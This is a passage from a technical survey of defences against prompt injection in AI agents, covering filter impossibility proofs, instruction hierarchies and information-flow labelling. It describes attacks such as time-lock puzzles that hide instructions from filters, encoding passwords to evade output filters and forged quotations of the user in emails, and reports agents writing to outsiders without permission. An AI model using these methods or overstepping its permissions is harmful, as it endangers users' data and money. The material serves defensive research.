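*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examines filters that judge text by its meaning rather than by fixed patterns. Part of its argument uses Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Text can contain programs, and a model may run them or follow their steps, so no filter can correctly classify every text by the behaviour it would lead to.

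The theorem assumes unlimited memory and text length, so, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, it does not strictly apply to real systems. Still, the difficulty of detecting viruses suggests that the practical problem is hard too. The theorem also rules out only a filter that is always right. A filter that rejects anything resembling code would be safe against malicious programs but make a coding agent useless.

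Their other theorem covers text of limited length, but only text the model produces. It assumes the model can apply any reversible code a user describes, such as shifting each letter by three places, and that the filter should treat an encoded forbidden text as forbidden. For any permitted text, some code turns a forbidden text into exactly that text. Without information about which codes the user can reverse, the filter must therefore permit everything or nothing.

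Glukhov and colleagues state that this theorem does not cover filters on input, so it does not prove that injections must get through. It matters once an injection has succeeded, because a hijacked agent could encode a password before sending it, and a filter that searches outgoing text for the password would miss it. The output filter in the previous section that let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks is not guaranteed to stop this.

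*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no input filter works if it runs much faster than the model and must let ordinary prompts through. An attacker can write harmful prompts that such a filter cannot distinguish from innocent ones.

The proof hides an instruction behind a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve:

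1. The attacker multiplies two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and chooses a number *r*. The key is what remains after squaring *r* a total of *t* times and dividing by *n*, or *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*.
2. Anyone who knows *p* and *q* can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2^*t* with its remainder on division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). The proof assumes that everyone else has to do the *t* squarings one after another.
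3. The attacker encrypts the harmful instruction with the key. The result looks like random digits, and the attacker uses these to choose between plausible next words while generating an ordinary-looking prompt.
4. The model recovers the digits from the choice of words, does the squarings, decrypts the instruction and follows it. The filter doesn't have time to do this, and the prompt looks normal to it.

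In a small example, *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. Squaring *r* ten times, keeping only the remainder on division by 77 each time, gives 16. The attacker instead divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates 2^4 = 16. In a real puzzle, *t* would be so large that only the shortcut is fast.

Ball and colleagues constructed a model that searches its input for time-lock puzzles, which no ordinary model does. They admit that this behaviour may be contrived, but argue that attacks which first looked artificial to cryptographers have later worked in practice. Still, the theorem doesn't settle whether a fast filter could protect any particular model on the market. Its reasoning doesn't depend on who wrote the text, so it should apply to a web page as well as to a user's prompt.

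The proof does identify a weakness in small filters. If an agent can decode a cipher or read a language that its filter cannot, an attacker can use that cipher or language to get text past the filter. A filter as capable as the agent would close this gap, but it would cost about as much to run as the agent, and developers would then have to make sure that the filter itself was trustworthy.

Ball and colleagues extend the result to filters that rewrite prompts, but only if the text contains a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern) that survives the filter's edits. The theorem does not cover filters that change the text enough to destroy the watermark.

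A proof about rewriters in Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, sounds more general than it is. They show that a rewriter cannot do all of these things at once:

- treat similar inputs similarly, in the mathematical sense of being continuous;
- leave every safe input unchanged;
- make every output safe.

The theorem assumes that the rewriter is continuous and leaves every safe input unchanged. It must then also leave unchanged an input on the boundary between safe and harmful, and that input is not safe. The proof checker Lean has verified the mathematics. The basic result shows only that a borderline input gets through. Bhatt and colleagues need a further assumption, about how steeply harm rises near the boundary, to show that clearly harmful inputs do too. Real filters, however, make abrupt choices, such as deleting a sentence or keeping it, and the theorem excludes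 blocklists and yes-or-no classifiers. It therefore has little bearing on most of the filters that agent developers use.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the simplest proof and the one most closely related to injection. Suppose an email requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. In one case this is true, and in another an attacker made it up. If the agent can't check, it has the same information in both cases, so it must pay with the same probability, *p*. It pays the attacker with probability *p* and refuses the honest employee with probability 1 − *p*, so the two error rates add up to 1 however intelligent the agent is. A filter in front of the agent doesn't help, because it lacks the same information.

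The proof requires two situations that the agent cannot tell apart, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it does not show such pairs always exist. A framework can tell the two situations apart by looking up the approval, verifying a digital signature or asking the user. They argue only informally for their broader claim that attackers will always find something no check covers. That argument is convincing for an assistant that handles a whole office inbox, but much less so for an agent with two or three narrow tasks.

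### Attacks that contain no command

The sentence about the department head's approval is a false statement of fact, so a filter that deletes instructions would not remove it. A false report of a product recall on a web page could likewise change which product an agent recommends. A document that leaves out every unfavourable figure can produce a biased summary even if each of its sentences is true. To catch these, a filter would need to know the facts already, and those are usually what the user sent the agent to find out.

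Whoever controls a tool's error messages can also influence what an agent tries next, because a capable agent looks for another way to finish the task when a tool fails. In August 2026, security researchers reported that ordinary-looking server responses could steer a coding agent towards running an attacker's code, according to fatherlinux (2026) in *Defending Your Agents Against Adversarial Trajectory Guidance (And Other Gnarly Things)*.

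Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian measured how well false claims of permission work. They tested an email assistant that ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and whose user had authorised it only to read. A second model, which had the assistant's system prompt, wrote emails to try to make the assistant send a reply. In each of 150 scenarios, the attacking model had three runs of up to 15 attempts. It succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, while the original emails succeeded in 0.67%.

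The most common trick was to invent an earlier message from the user and quote it in the email thread. In one case, the assistant identified a plain claim of authorisation as a prompt injection, but it accepted a later version with a forged quotation as the user's own words. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, succeeding 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. The only harm was an unwanted reply, and an assistant might be more careful about a payment. A filter working from the text alone could not have exposed the forgery, but the framework could have, because it has a record of every message the user sent.

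An agent can exceed its permissions even when nobody deceives it. In 100 further scenarios, a colleague's email combined a task the agent was allowed to do, such as updating a tracker, with one it was not allowed to do, writing to an outsider. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. This rule helped more than cleaning the email could have, because the email contained nothing false or hidden.

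### Training models to rank instructions

Model developers instead train the model to give instructions different weight depending on their source. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, the instruction hierarchy. The system message ranks highest, followed by the developer's message, the user's message and finally tool results.

The rule starts with every possible response. It goes through the sources from highest rank to lowest, and at each one keeps only the responses that satisfy its instructions. If this would leave no response, the rule ignores that source's conflicting instructions and continues. So if the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model refuses.

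To train this behaviour, Guo and colleagues had an attacking model write a low-ranking message, test it on the model in training and revise it based on the result. A short program then graded the trained model's responses, and reinforcement learning rewarded the correct ones. Some tasks penalised refusing harmless requests, because a model could otherwise score well by refusing everything.

GPT-5 Mini's average score across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its score against people who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The side effects were fairly small, although its win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat comparisons fell from 71% to 66%.

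Larger models now score higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a score of 99.99% against users who try to override higher-ranking instructions and 99.79% against instructions hidden in third-party content. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 96.23% against hidden instructions. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports 97.13% against hidden instructions for the related model GPT-6 Sol. In a June 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result until then on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

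These models resist injection much better than the classifiers in the previous section detect it. But a per-attempt score can understate the risk, because an attacker can send many emails. If each attempt had a 0.21% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be about 88%. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. On a set of 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

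A framework that works with any model cannot count on scores like these. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, which followed the instruction hierarchy between 32.9% and 97.8% of the time. Some models handled conflicts between system and user well but did worse when a tool result conflicted with the user, which is the case that matters for indirect injection.

Ranking instructions also resolves only conflicts between them. A false statement doesn't conflict with any instruction, and neither does an emailed request to copy in another address if the user never mentioned copies. Under the rule as Guo and colleagues write it, the model would be right to follow that request.

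Training a model to resist injections can even worsen its judgement. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign, a version trained this way. The user had asked only for a summary, so neither model should have replied to anyone. When an email's sender falsely claimed authority, the original model replied 54.0% of the time and SecAlign 88.2%. Neither model obeyed any of 4,300 injections written by people, but when asked to warn the user about suspicious content, the original model flagged 89.8% of them and SecAlign only 54.6%.

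SecAlign is one defence on an older open model, and newer training may avoid this problem, though there are signs that it persists. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card for those models, reports better resistance to indirect injection but describes accepting unverifiable claims of authorisation as a relative weakness of Mythos 5.1.

### Numbers, dates and fixed lists

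Sanitisation works when a developer can define in advance exactly what counts as valid input. If an agent needs the due date from a stranger's invoice, ordinary code can read the date field, pass on a day, month and year, and reject anything else. An instruction to forward the mailbox is not a date, so it never reaches the agent. The same method works for a number within a set range, or a choice from a list such as "invoice", "complaint" and "other". As with a parameterised query, the code does not have to judge whether the text is malicious, because none of the permitted values is an instruction. A later section describes how a quarantined model can extract such values from longer text.

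Glukhov and colleagues extend the idea to whole sentences. A developer writes a set of templates, such as one for an email requesting a meeting on a given date about a given topic. A model picks the template that best fits the incoming email. The details are stored separately, and the agent receives only the template with placeholders such as "[Topic]". Because the set is small, the developer can check in advance what every template does.

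An agent that accepts only inputs matching a template loses most of what makes language useful. A customer's explanation of what went wrong doesn't fit a template, and neither does a contract clause that the user wants explained. Many safe emails don't fit one either. Glukhov and colleagues point out that if inputs are limited to templates and the model's responses are deterministic, a lookup table could replace the model.

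Placeholders also help only as long as their contents stay out of the model's context. A topic line is free text, so if the framework later inserts it into a prompt, the model can follow any instruction it contains.

A value can pass validation and still be false. An attacker can't use a date field to give the agent an order, but can enter the wrong date there or an inflated amount in an amount field. Limiting the amount caps the loss but doesn't prevent the fraud.

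Restricting values keeps instructions out better than it prevents leaks. In the worst case that Glukhov and colleagues describe, an attacker who can question a model repeatedly needs only two permitted answers to extract a secret. The attacker asks for one binary digit at a time, and the model answers "yes" for 1 and "no" for 0. At eight digits per character, a ten-character password takes 80 answers.

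## Labelling data and carrying the labels through the agent loop

Most of what an agent reads doesn't fit a template or a fixed list of values. A framework can leave such text unchanged but label it, and limit what the agent does with anything derived from it. The framework then needs a rule for combining different labels, which computer scientists worked out fifty years ago.

### From military files to agents

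Ordinary access control limits which files a program may open, but not what the program does with the contents afterwards. A program with permission to read a top-secret file could copy it into an unclassified one. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, addressed this by giving every file, variable and user a security class, and allowing information to move between classes only in approved directions.

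If information may move from class A to class B and from B to C, it must also be allowed to move from A to C, because a program could get the same result in two steps. Denning showed that, under a few requirements like this one, the classes form what mathematicians call a lattice. Any sequence of secure operations is therefore also secure, so software can check a long run one step at a time.

Programmers adopted a simpler version called taint checking. The programming language Perl has supported it since at least 1989. In taint mode, Perl marks file contents, command-line arguments and other outside input as tainted. It stops with an error if tainted data would affect a command that changes files or starts another program. Adoption elsewhere was patchy. In 1996 Netscape added tainting to its browser but left it switched off, and no other browser maker implemented it.

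*We are Family*, by Balliu, Schoepe and Sabelfeld, describes a gap between full information-flow control, which has formal guarantees but little practical impact, and taint tracking, which is useful for finding bugs but lacks formal assurance. Costa and colleagues use Denning's lattice from information-flow control for the labels, and taint tracking to pass them through an agent's loop.

### How labels combine

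A label lattice consists of a set of labels, an order and a join. The order, written A ⊑ B, means that data labelled A may flow to a place labelled B, so B is at least as restrictive as A. The join, written A ⊔ B, is the least restrictive label to which data labelled A and data labelled B may both flow. Data derived from two sources gets the join of their labels, which keeps the restrictions on both sources without blocking uses permitted for both.

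The two simplest lattices have two labels each:

- For integrity, trusted ⊑ untrusted, and trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted.
- For confidentiality, public ⊑ secret, and public ⊔ secret = secret.

It may seem odd to put untrusted above trusted, but the order ranks labels by how many restrictions apply, and untrusted data has more.

A framework that tracks both properties uses pairs of labels, which form a product lattice. One pair is below another only if it is at or below it in both parts. There are four pairs, with (trusted, public) at the bottom and (untrusted, secret) at the top. The other two are not comparable, since each is stricter in one respect. A company database might return (trusted, secret) data and a web page (untrusted, public) data. An agent that reads both gets this label:

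```
(trusted, secret) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, secret)
```

Neither source had that label. The label means that two parts of the lethal trifecta are now in the same context, so the framework has to monitor any tool that can send data out.

Two levels of secrecy are too coarse for an office, where most documents are open to some people and closed to others. A confidentiality label can instead be a set of permitted readers. A label with fewer readers is more restrictive, so {Alex, Priya} ⊑ {Alex}. A person may read something derived from two documents only if they could read both, so the join of two reader sets is their intersection. Integrity labels can also be sets, listing everyone who could have written the data. Their join is the union, because anyone who could have written either source could have influenced the result.

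Some papers invert the lattice. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), for example, puts the most restrictive labels at the bottom and combines labels with an operation called a meet, which gives the same results.

### Two emails and a reply

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post from June 2026, gives an example with reader sets. Alex asks an agent to deal with the unanswered emails in an inbox. One is from Priya and previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, a curious colleague who isn't authorised to see the figures yet. The agent might include the figures in its reply to Marco, even though nobody is attacking it.

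Once the agent has read both emails, the framework calculates who may read text based on them:

```
{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}
```

Marco is not in the intersection, so the framework can't send him the reply without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco in, the readers of that email would have been Alex, Priya and Marco. The intersection would have been {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could have sent the reply without asking Alex.

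The calculation depends on what the agent has read, not on the wording of the reply. A reply to Marco that only promises an answer on Monday also gets the label {Alex} and needs approval. So does a reply to Priya about her own figures, because she isn't allowed to read Marco's email. If the agent had answered Priya before opening Marco's email, the label would still have been {Alex, Priya} and the reply could have been sent without approval. The order in which an agent reads and acts therefore affects how often the user has to approve an action.

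### The taint-tracking loop

Costa and colleagues add labels to every message, tool call, argument and stored item in the ordinary agent loop. Their version works like this:

1. The framework labels the system message and the user's request. By default both are (trusted, public), the lowest label.
2. It appends the newest message to the conversation history. The history's new label is the join of its old label and the label of the message.
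3. To get the next output, it gives the model the history and the tool descriptions. The output's label is the join of the labels on everything the model received.
4. If the output is a tool call, the choice of function and each of the arguments inherit the output's label.
5. Before running the tool, the framework checks the labelled call against a policy. If the check fails, the tool does not run.
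6. If the check passes, the tool runs. The label of its result is the join of the labels on the call, on the arguments and on all stored data that the tool may have read. Stored data that the tool may have changed gets the same label.
7. The result becomes the newest message, and the framework returns to step 2. If the model's output is a final answer instead of a tool call, the answer keeps the output's label and the loop ends.

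In step 3, the framework follows the cautious rule mentioned earlier and assumes that every message influenced the output. If a stranger's email is in the history, an email address supplied by the user becomes untrusted even when the model copies it correctly into a tool call. Perl uses a similar rule, in which one tainted value taints a whole expression. Perl's designers could have tracked each operation separately, but they chose this rule for efficiency. An agent framework doesn't have that option unless it can trace influence inside the model, which the next section covers.

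Step 6 stops an attacker from routing text through a tool to remove its label. If an agent reads a stranger's email and saves a note about it in the calendar, the note is labelled untrusted. When another tool later reads the calendar, that tool's result is labelled untrusted too.

The loop has a weakness when a single tool both reads and sends data, because the framework checks the call in step 5 but does not add the labels of the data the tool read until step 6. Kravchenko and colleagues tested a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside address in one call. A check on the current labels would allow this call, because they do not yet reflect the ledger. Their framework requires each tool to declare in advance which restrictions its result will add, and checks the call against the label that would result. It also checks the actual result before adding it to the context,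 but if the declaration was wrong, the email has already been sent by then.

### Who assigns the first label

Somebody has to decide how to label each source. The loop passes those labels on, but it can't detect a label that was wrong to begin with.

A tool's author usually knows most about where its data comes from. Microsoft worked with GitHub to add optional labels to GitHub's Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. Files and issues from public repositories are labelled "public" and "untrusted", and those from private repositories are labelled "private" and "trusted". If the tool's author provides no labels, a developer can write a wrapper function that runs the tool and labels its result. A gateway between the agent and several tool servers can label the results from all of them.

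A framework can also infer cautious labels from general facts about a tool. Microsoft suggests treating results as untrusted if the tool reaches systems outside a closed set, and as private if the tool requires a login. It also suggests assuming that every argument may flow into the result.

All of these rules can mislabel data. An employee might paste a customer's bug report into a private repository, and GitHub's rule would then treat any injection in the report as trusted. Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, though they note that people may have shared it more widely. If so, the label is too strict, and the framework will ask for approval more often than necessary. A label that is too lenient does much more damage, because everything derived from the data can inherit the mistake, and later checks may pass without any sign of a problem.

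Costa and colleagues did not test for labelling errors in their evaluation. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it, so the labels covered every place where an attack could appear in the benchmark. This is a fair way to test the mechanism alone. A real company doesn't know in advance where attackers will write, so its results will depend on how well it labels its tools.

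A framework needs a default for data that has no label. If it treats unlabelled data as trusted, untrusted data can get through any tool that someone forgot to label. If it treats the data as untrusted, it blocks a lot of ordinary work until all the tools are labelled. Kravchenko and colleagues instead mark unlabelled results as "Unknown", a label outside the order of trust. An agent can keep using unknown data until a policy check requires the missing label. A function approved by the operator can then assign one, but it can't be more permissive than a limit set in advance. If there is no such function, the check fails. A company can therefore add labels tool by tool, although the refusals will affect the most important calls.

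If a tool returns twenty emails and one is from a stranger, a single label for the whole result marks all twenty as untrusted. Labelling each field separately avoids this. Costa and colleagues labelled fields one level deep and gave any nested structure a single label.

Finer labels don't help much if the framework puts every field into the context, because the history's label is then the join of all the fields' labels. They help only when the framework can keep some fields out of the context, for example by storing them in variables, which a later section explains. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists how finely to label data within the context as an open challenge, since a model processes one stream of tokens that may combine several sources.

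Small exceptions in a tracking scheme can also become loopholes. Perl tracks taint separately for each element of a list but never for the keys of a lookup table, so a program can remove the taint from any value by using it as a key.

### Leaks through the choice of tool

The loop tracks explicit flows, in which an agent copies data from one place to another. A program can also reveal a secret without copying it. In an example from Denning, a program sets *b* to 0 if *a* is 0, and otherwise leaves *b* unchanged. If *b* was 1 beforehand, anyone who sees *b* afterwards knows whether *a* was 0. This is an implicit flow, and it occurs even when *a* is not 0 and the program never executes the assignment.

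An agent can do the same thing through its choice of tool:

```
if salary > 100000 then open_tax_page()
else open_jobs_page()
```

Suppose the salary is secret, the functions take no arguments, and an outsider can see visits to both pages. Neither call contains the salary, but the outsider learns whether it is above 100,000.

A program with the noninterference property cannot leak in this way. For any two starting states that differ only in their secrets, everything an outsider can observe must be the same. The salary example violates noninterference because a salary of 120,000 leads to a visit to one page and 50,000 to the other.

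Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, in *Explicit Secrecy*, define a property that fits what taint tracking can actually enforce. Take one run of a program, keep the operations that changed data, and ignore the conditions that led to them. Call the combined effect of these operations *g*. Explicit secrecy requires that, for any two starting states *d*₁ and *d*₂ with the same public data,

```
g(d₁) and g(d₂) also have the same public data.
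```

With a salary of 120,000, *g* only opens the tax page. Applying *g* to a starting state with a salary of 50,000 still opens the tax page, so the public effect is the same. The other branch passes the test in the same way, so the program satisfies explicit secrecy even though it leaks. If the agent had put the salary in the page's web address, the address would have changed with the salary and the program would have failed.

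A program can satisfy explicit secrecy without satisfying noninterference, and vice versa, so explicit secrecy isn't simply a weaker form of noninterference. For example, a program that publishes a secret salary if it is zero, and publishes zero otherwise, always publishes zero. It reveals nothing about the salary, so it satisfies noninterference. But when the salary is zero, the program copies the secret directly to the public output, which violates explicit secrecy. The opposite case, where a program satisfies explicit secrecy but violates noninterference, matters more for agents because the program really does leak the secret.

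Costa and colleagues show that their loop can enforce explicit secrecy, assuming the model always gives the same output for the same input. They do not claim noninterference, which they argue would essentially require a framework to forbid any tool that may change public data once the agent has called a tool that may read secrets. Under that rule, an agent that had read a private email could do very little that outsiders could see. They note that phone-monitoring tools and web browsers have made the same compromise.

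The loop contains the information needed to stop the salary leak. The model chose the page after reading the salary, so the call inherits the label secret. But Costa and colleagues' confidentiality rule checks only the labels on arguments, and these calls have none. A rule that checked the label on the call itself would prevent the leak, but it would also block most other public actions after the agent has read anything secret.

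This compromise is riskier for agents than for ordinary software. Schoepe and colleagues warn that ignoring implicit flows is especially unsafe with malicious code, whose author can choose which flows to exploit. An injected instruction can put an attacker in a similar position. If an outsider can tell sixteen harmless-looking calls apart, each call can reveal four bits, and five calls are enough to reveal a six-digit security code. Integrity labels reduce this danger because a call chosen after reading the attacker's text is untrusted, and a policy can refuse it if the policy covers those harmless-looking tools.

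Tracking implicit flows is easier when the branches are visible in code. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) has the planning model write a complete plan, including its conditions, before any tool runs. The framework can then label everything that depends on each condition. In the ordinary loop, the model chooses between branches internally, where the framework cannot inspect the choice.

### How one email marks the rest of a run

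Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise an inbox that contains a newsletter from an outside company, and then to book a meeting room. Once the agent has read the newsletter, the history and every later tool call are labelled untrusted. A policy that requires trusted calls for bookings will then block the booking or ask the user to approve it, even though the room has nothing to do with the newsletter.

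This spread of restrictive labels is called label creep, and it happens because joining labels can only keep a restriction or add one. With two levels of integrity and two of confidentiality, a history's label can change at most twice in a run, once to untrusted and once to secret. After that, all the calls the model makes from the history have the same label, so a policy can no longer use the labels to distinguish risky calls from safe ones. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that if a call fails because its label is too restrictive, nothing the agent reads afterwards, including trusted data, can make it pass.

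The history of a long run is very likely to become untrusted. If a share *q* of tool results is untrusted and the results are independent, the chance that the history is still trusted after *n* results is (1 − *q*)^*n*. If one result in ten is untrusted, only 12% of runs still have a trusted history after twenty results.

The effect on utility can be severe. Costa and colleagues ran the basic agent on AgentDojo without any attacks, first with no policy and then with labels and policy checks:

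| Environment | Utility without policy checks | Utility with policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% |

Performance on Travel did not drop, because the policy let many of its tools run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaked. How much labels reduce performance therefore depends heavily on which actions the policy restricts.

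Label creep accounts for only part of the lost utility. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, so untrusted text determines the payment. More precise tracking would not make these tasks safe. *Sightline* (2026) separates the two cases by counting a label as creep only if the input it came from did not flow into the tool call. Its tracking method removed half of the creep from an agent running a small open model, Qwen3-8B, but missed real flows in 3.9% of episodes.

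The other remedy is to lower a label on purpose. A framework can endorse untrusted data, treating it as trusted for a defined purpose, or declassify secret data, releasing it to a wider audience. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that established systems support both and agents may need them for legitimate work such as following outside documentation.

Endorsement is only as reliable as the check behind it. In Perl, a programmer removes the taint from a value by matching it against a pattern and keeping the part that matched. A strict pattern might allow only letters, digits and a few symbols, but a pattern that matches any text also removes the taint, and Perl gives no warning. Agent developers could easily make the same mistake by endorsing any document that an injection classifier has passed.

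### Stored memory and messages between agents

A new session with an empty history starts with the lowest label. This is a simple way to limit label creep, but it becomes dangerous if the agent's memory lasts between sessions. If the framework saves text without its label, an attacker's text can come back later as trusted data.

Girrens and Wang describe a user who asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and remember the details. The invoice contains an attacker's bank account number and a hidden instruction. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed the day before. The planning model might follow the stored instruction, or it might plan exactly the payment the user wanted but send it to the attacker's account.

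The framework saves each result with its label. When the user makes a new request, the planning model receives only a description of what is in memory. When the framework carries out the plan, it retrieves the stored value with its original label, so Tuesday's payment depends on an account number that is still untrusted.

AgentDojo resets the agent's memory after each task, so Girrens and Wang built a version whose tasks span several requests. A standard fixed attack succeeded against their framework in 0.2% of cases. Baseline utility fell from 62.5% without labels to 35.3% with them, mainly because the framework rejected plans in which untrusted results affected sensitive actions. When a later request needed a stored result that was available, the agent still retrieved it 89.9% of the time with labels, compared with 95.4% without them.

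The record of labels also needs protection, since anyone who can edit it can relabel untrusted data as trusted. Wang and colleagues surveyed provenance records and found that few publications report records that would reveal tampering.

Labels have to accompany messages between agents for the same reason. If one agent reads a stranger's email and sends a summary to another, the second agent's history should become untrusted too. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated how far labels spread in multi-agent systems, without using a language model. Each task was a set of tool calls. Some calls depended on the results of others, and some introduced a sensitive label. An agent that received labelled data kept the label for the rest of the task, even if it only passed the data on. The simulation measured the share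 of tool calls that introduced the sensitive label or ran under it.

The layout of the connections between agents made a moderate difference. With five working agents and four sensitive calls out of twenty, routing messages through a central coordinator raised the share of affected calls by about five percentage points over the ideal layout, and connecting the agents in a ring raised it by about three. Direct links between all the agents did not raise it, because no agent had to handle data meant for another. These figures assume that a coordinator reads everything it forwards. A coordinator that forwarded sealed messages would not pick up their labels.

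Dividing the work among more agents also reduced the spread, since each agent had a separate history. But the number of links to monitor can grow much faster than the number of agents. If every agent is linked directly to every other, five agents have 10 links and twenty have 190. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents, such as one that handles only banking, helped without adding links.

Gregory and colleagues conclude that system design can reduce label creep but cannot prevent it, and that agents will also need safe ways to declassify data. Their measure somewhat overstates the damage, because a policy might not block a call that has a sensitive label. When ten of the twenty calls introduce sensitive data themselves, at least half count as affected under any layout.

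## Tracing influence through the model itself

The taint-tracking loop treats everything in an agent's context as having influenced the agent's next output. This assumption is safe because any word in the context can affect any word of the output, but it is often wrong and leads to label creep.

A more precise tracker would drop the labels of inputs that had no effect on the output, but it might also drop the label of one that did. Searching the output for copied text can miss an input's influence, because a model can paraphrase a secret without reusing any of its phrases. A web page can also persuade an agent to call a different tool without any of the page's words appearing in the call. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes passing labels through a model as an open problem. Costa and colleagues say their framework could accommodate more precise methods, but they left them out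 for simplicity.

### Answering again without the untrusted text

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, run the model a second time. Suppose a user asks for the population of New York, and a web search returns one trusted result and one untrusted result. Their method works like this:

1. The model answers from both results, as usual.
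2. The framework removes the untrusted result and calculates how likely the model would be to give the same answer without it.
3. If the answer is still nearly as likely, the model answers again from the trusted result alone. The framework discards the old answer and labels the new one trusted.
4. If the answer has become much less likely, the output keeps its untrusted label.

Step 2 uses perplexity, which is 1 divided by the (geometric) average probability that the model gives to each token of the answer. The answer passes if

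```
perplexity without the untrusted text − perplexity with it ≤ λ
```

where λ is a tolerance that the developer chooses. If the average probability is 0.8 with both results and 0.75 with only the trusted one, perplexity rises from 1.25 to 1.33. This passes at λ = 0.2, the value used for the agent test below. If the probability falls to 0.1, perplexity rises to 10 and the answer fails.

The agent test had 40 hand-written conversations, and in 20 of them the trusted documents were enough. The method found the better label in 17 of those 20 with the smaller of two Llama 2 models and in 19 with the larger. It also removed the untrusted label in one or two conversations where the answer needed the untrusted document.

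News articles were harder for the method. Of 647 questions whose label could be improved, it improved the label for 57% with the smaller model and 39% with the larger. When it assigned a more permissive label, it had overlooked a necessary source in 23% of cases with the smaller model and 19% with the larger. The best value of λ also differed between test sets, so a developer would have to tune it.

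These mistakes can make an answer worse, but they don't let untrusted text into an answer labelled trusted, because the model never sees that text on its second run. This holds even if an injection has distorted the estimate in step 2. The untrusted text can still have an indirect influence, because the framework uses the original answer to decide whether to relabel. If some documents are secret, someone who sees an answer labelled public could infer that they weren't needed. This is an implicit flow, like the choice of web page in the salary example.

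With two labels, the method needs one extra scoring pass and one extra answer. With many incomparable labels, the number of passes can grow exponentially with the number of documents. The method relabels the output before anything uses it, so a policy check can still block a tool call.

The method can't help when the task depends on the untrusted document. An attacker can also add distracting text that prevents the label from improving, which makes the agent less useful but not less safe.

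### Reconstructing a run after it ends

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, work from the log of a finished run. Their system, NeuroTaint, builds a graph that connects each risky tool call to the untrusted sources the agent had read by then, including text saved in memory during an earlier session. It then looks for evidence that a source actually affected the call:

- a random marker that NeuroTaint attached to the source when the agent read it;
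- wording that the source and the call have in common;
- similar meaning, measured by a small model that compares texts;
- similar meaning between the call and a single passage of a long source.

If it finds none of these, it prompts a language model to compare the agent's history with a version in which neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", replaces the source. The model judges whether the agent would still have made the call. This can reveal that a web page changed the agent's choice of tool, even if none of the page's text appears in the call.

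Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks, to test NeuroTaint. In half of the scenarios, untrusted text was meant to affect a risky call. NeuroTaint detected 187 of these 200 cases and raised false alarms in 16 of the other 200. Most of the 13 misses involved text that the agent had paraphrased several times. NeuroTaint caught 37 of the 40 cases where the text influenced only the agent's decision.

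These figures come from tests in which the agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini. When it ran on Claude Opus 4.6, the share of flows NeuroTaint detected fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. Cai and colleagues labelled each scenario by its intended outcome, so an attack that the stronger model ignored still counted as a flow NeuroTaint should have detected. The drop therefore reflects both missed flows and flows that never occurred.

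The study also compares NeuroTaint with FIDES, the system built by Costa and colleagues, and reports that FIDES detected 108 flows and raised 106 false alarms. This is weak evidence against conservative tracking, because the FIDES baseline looked for known paths between tools and flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks. If it had applied the join rule in full, it would have marked every call made after the agent read untrusted text in the same session. It would then have missed far fewer flows but raised more false alarms.

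NeuroTaint adds about 0.25 seconds of analysis per run, and each question to the judging model uses 457 tokens on average. The analysis happens after the run, so it can show which email caused a payment but can't stop the payment.

### Measuring how strongly an input moves the output

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) measures influence while the model is generating text. A model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The paper's method, Geometric Information Flow, estimates how much the probabilities for the next token would change if the embeddings of one passage shifted slightly at random. If the probabilities would barely change, the passage has little influence.

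The quantity they want is the mutual information between the shift and the next token, meaning how much an observer who sees the token learns about the shift. Nobody can calculate this exactly for a large model, so they approximate it with

```
score = ½ × [log(1 + τm₁) + log(1 + τm₂) + …]
```

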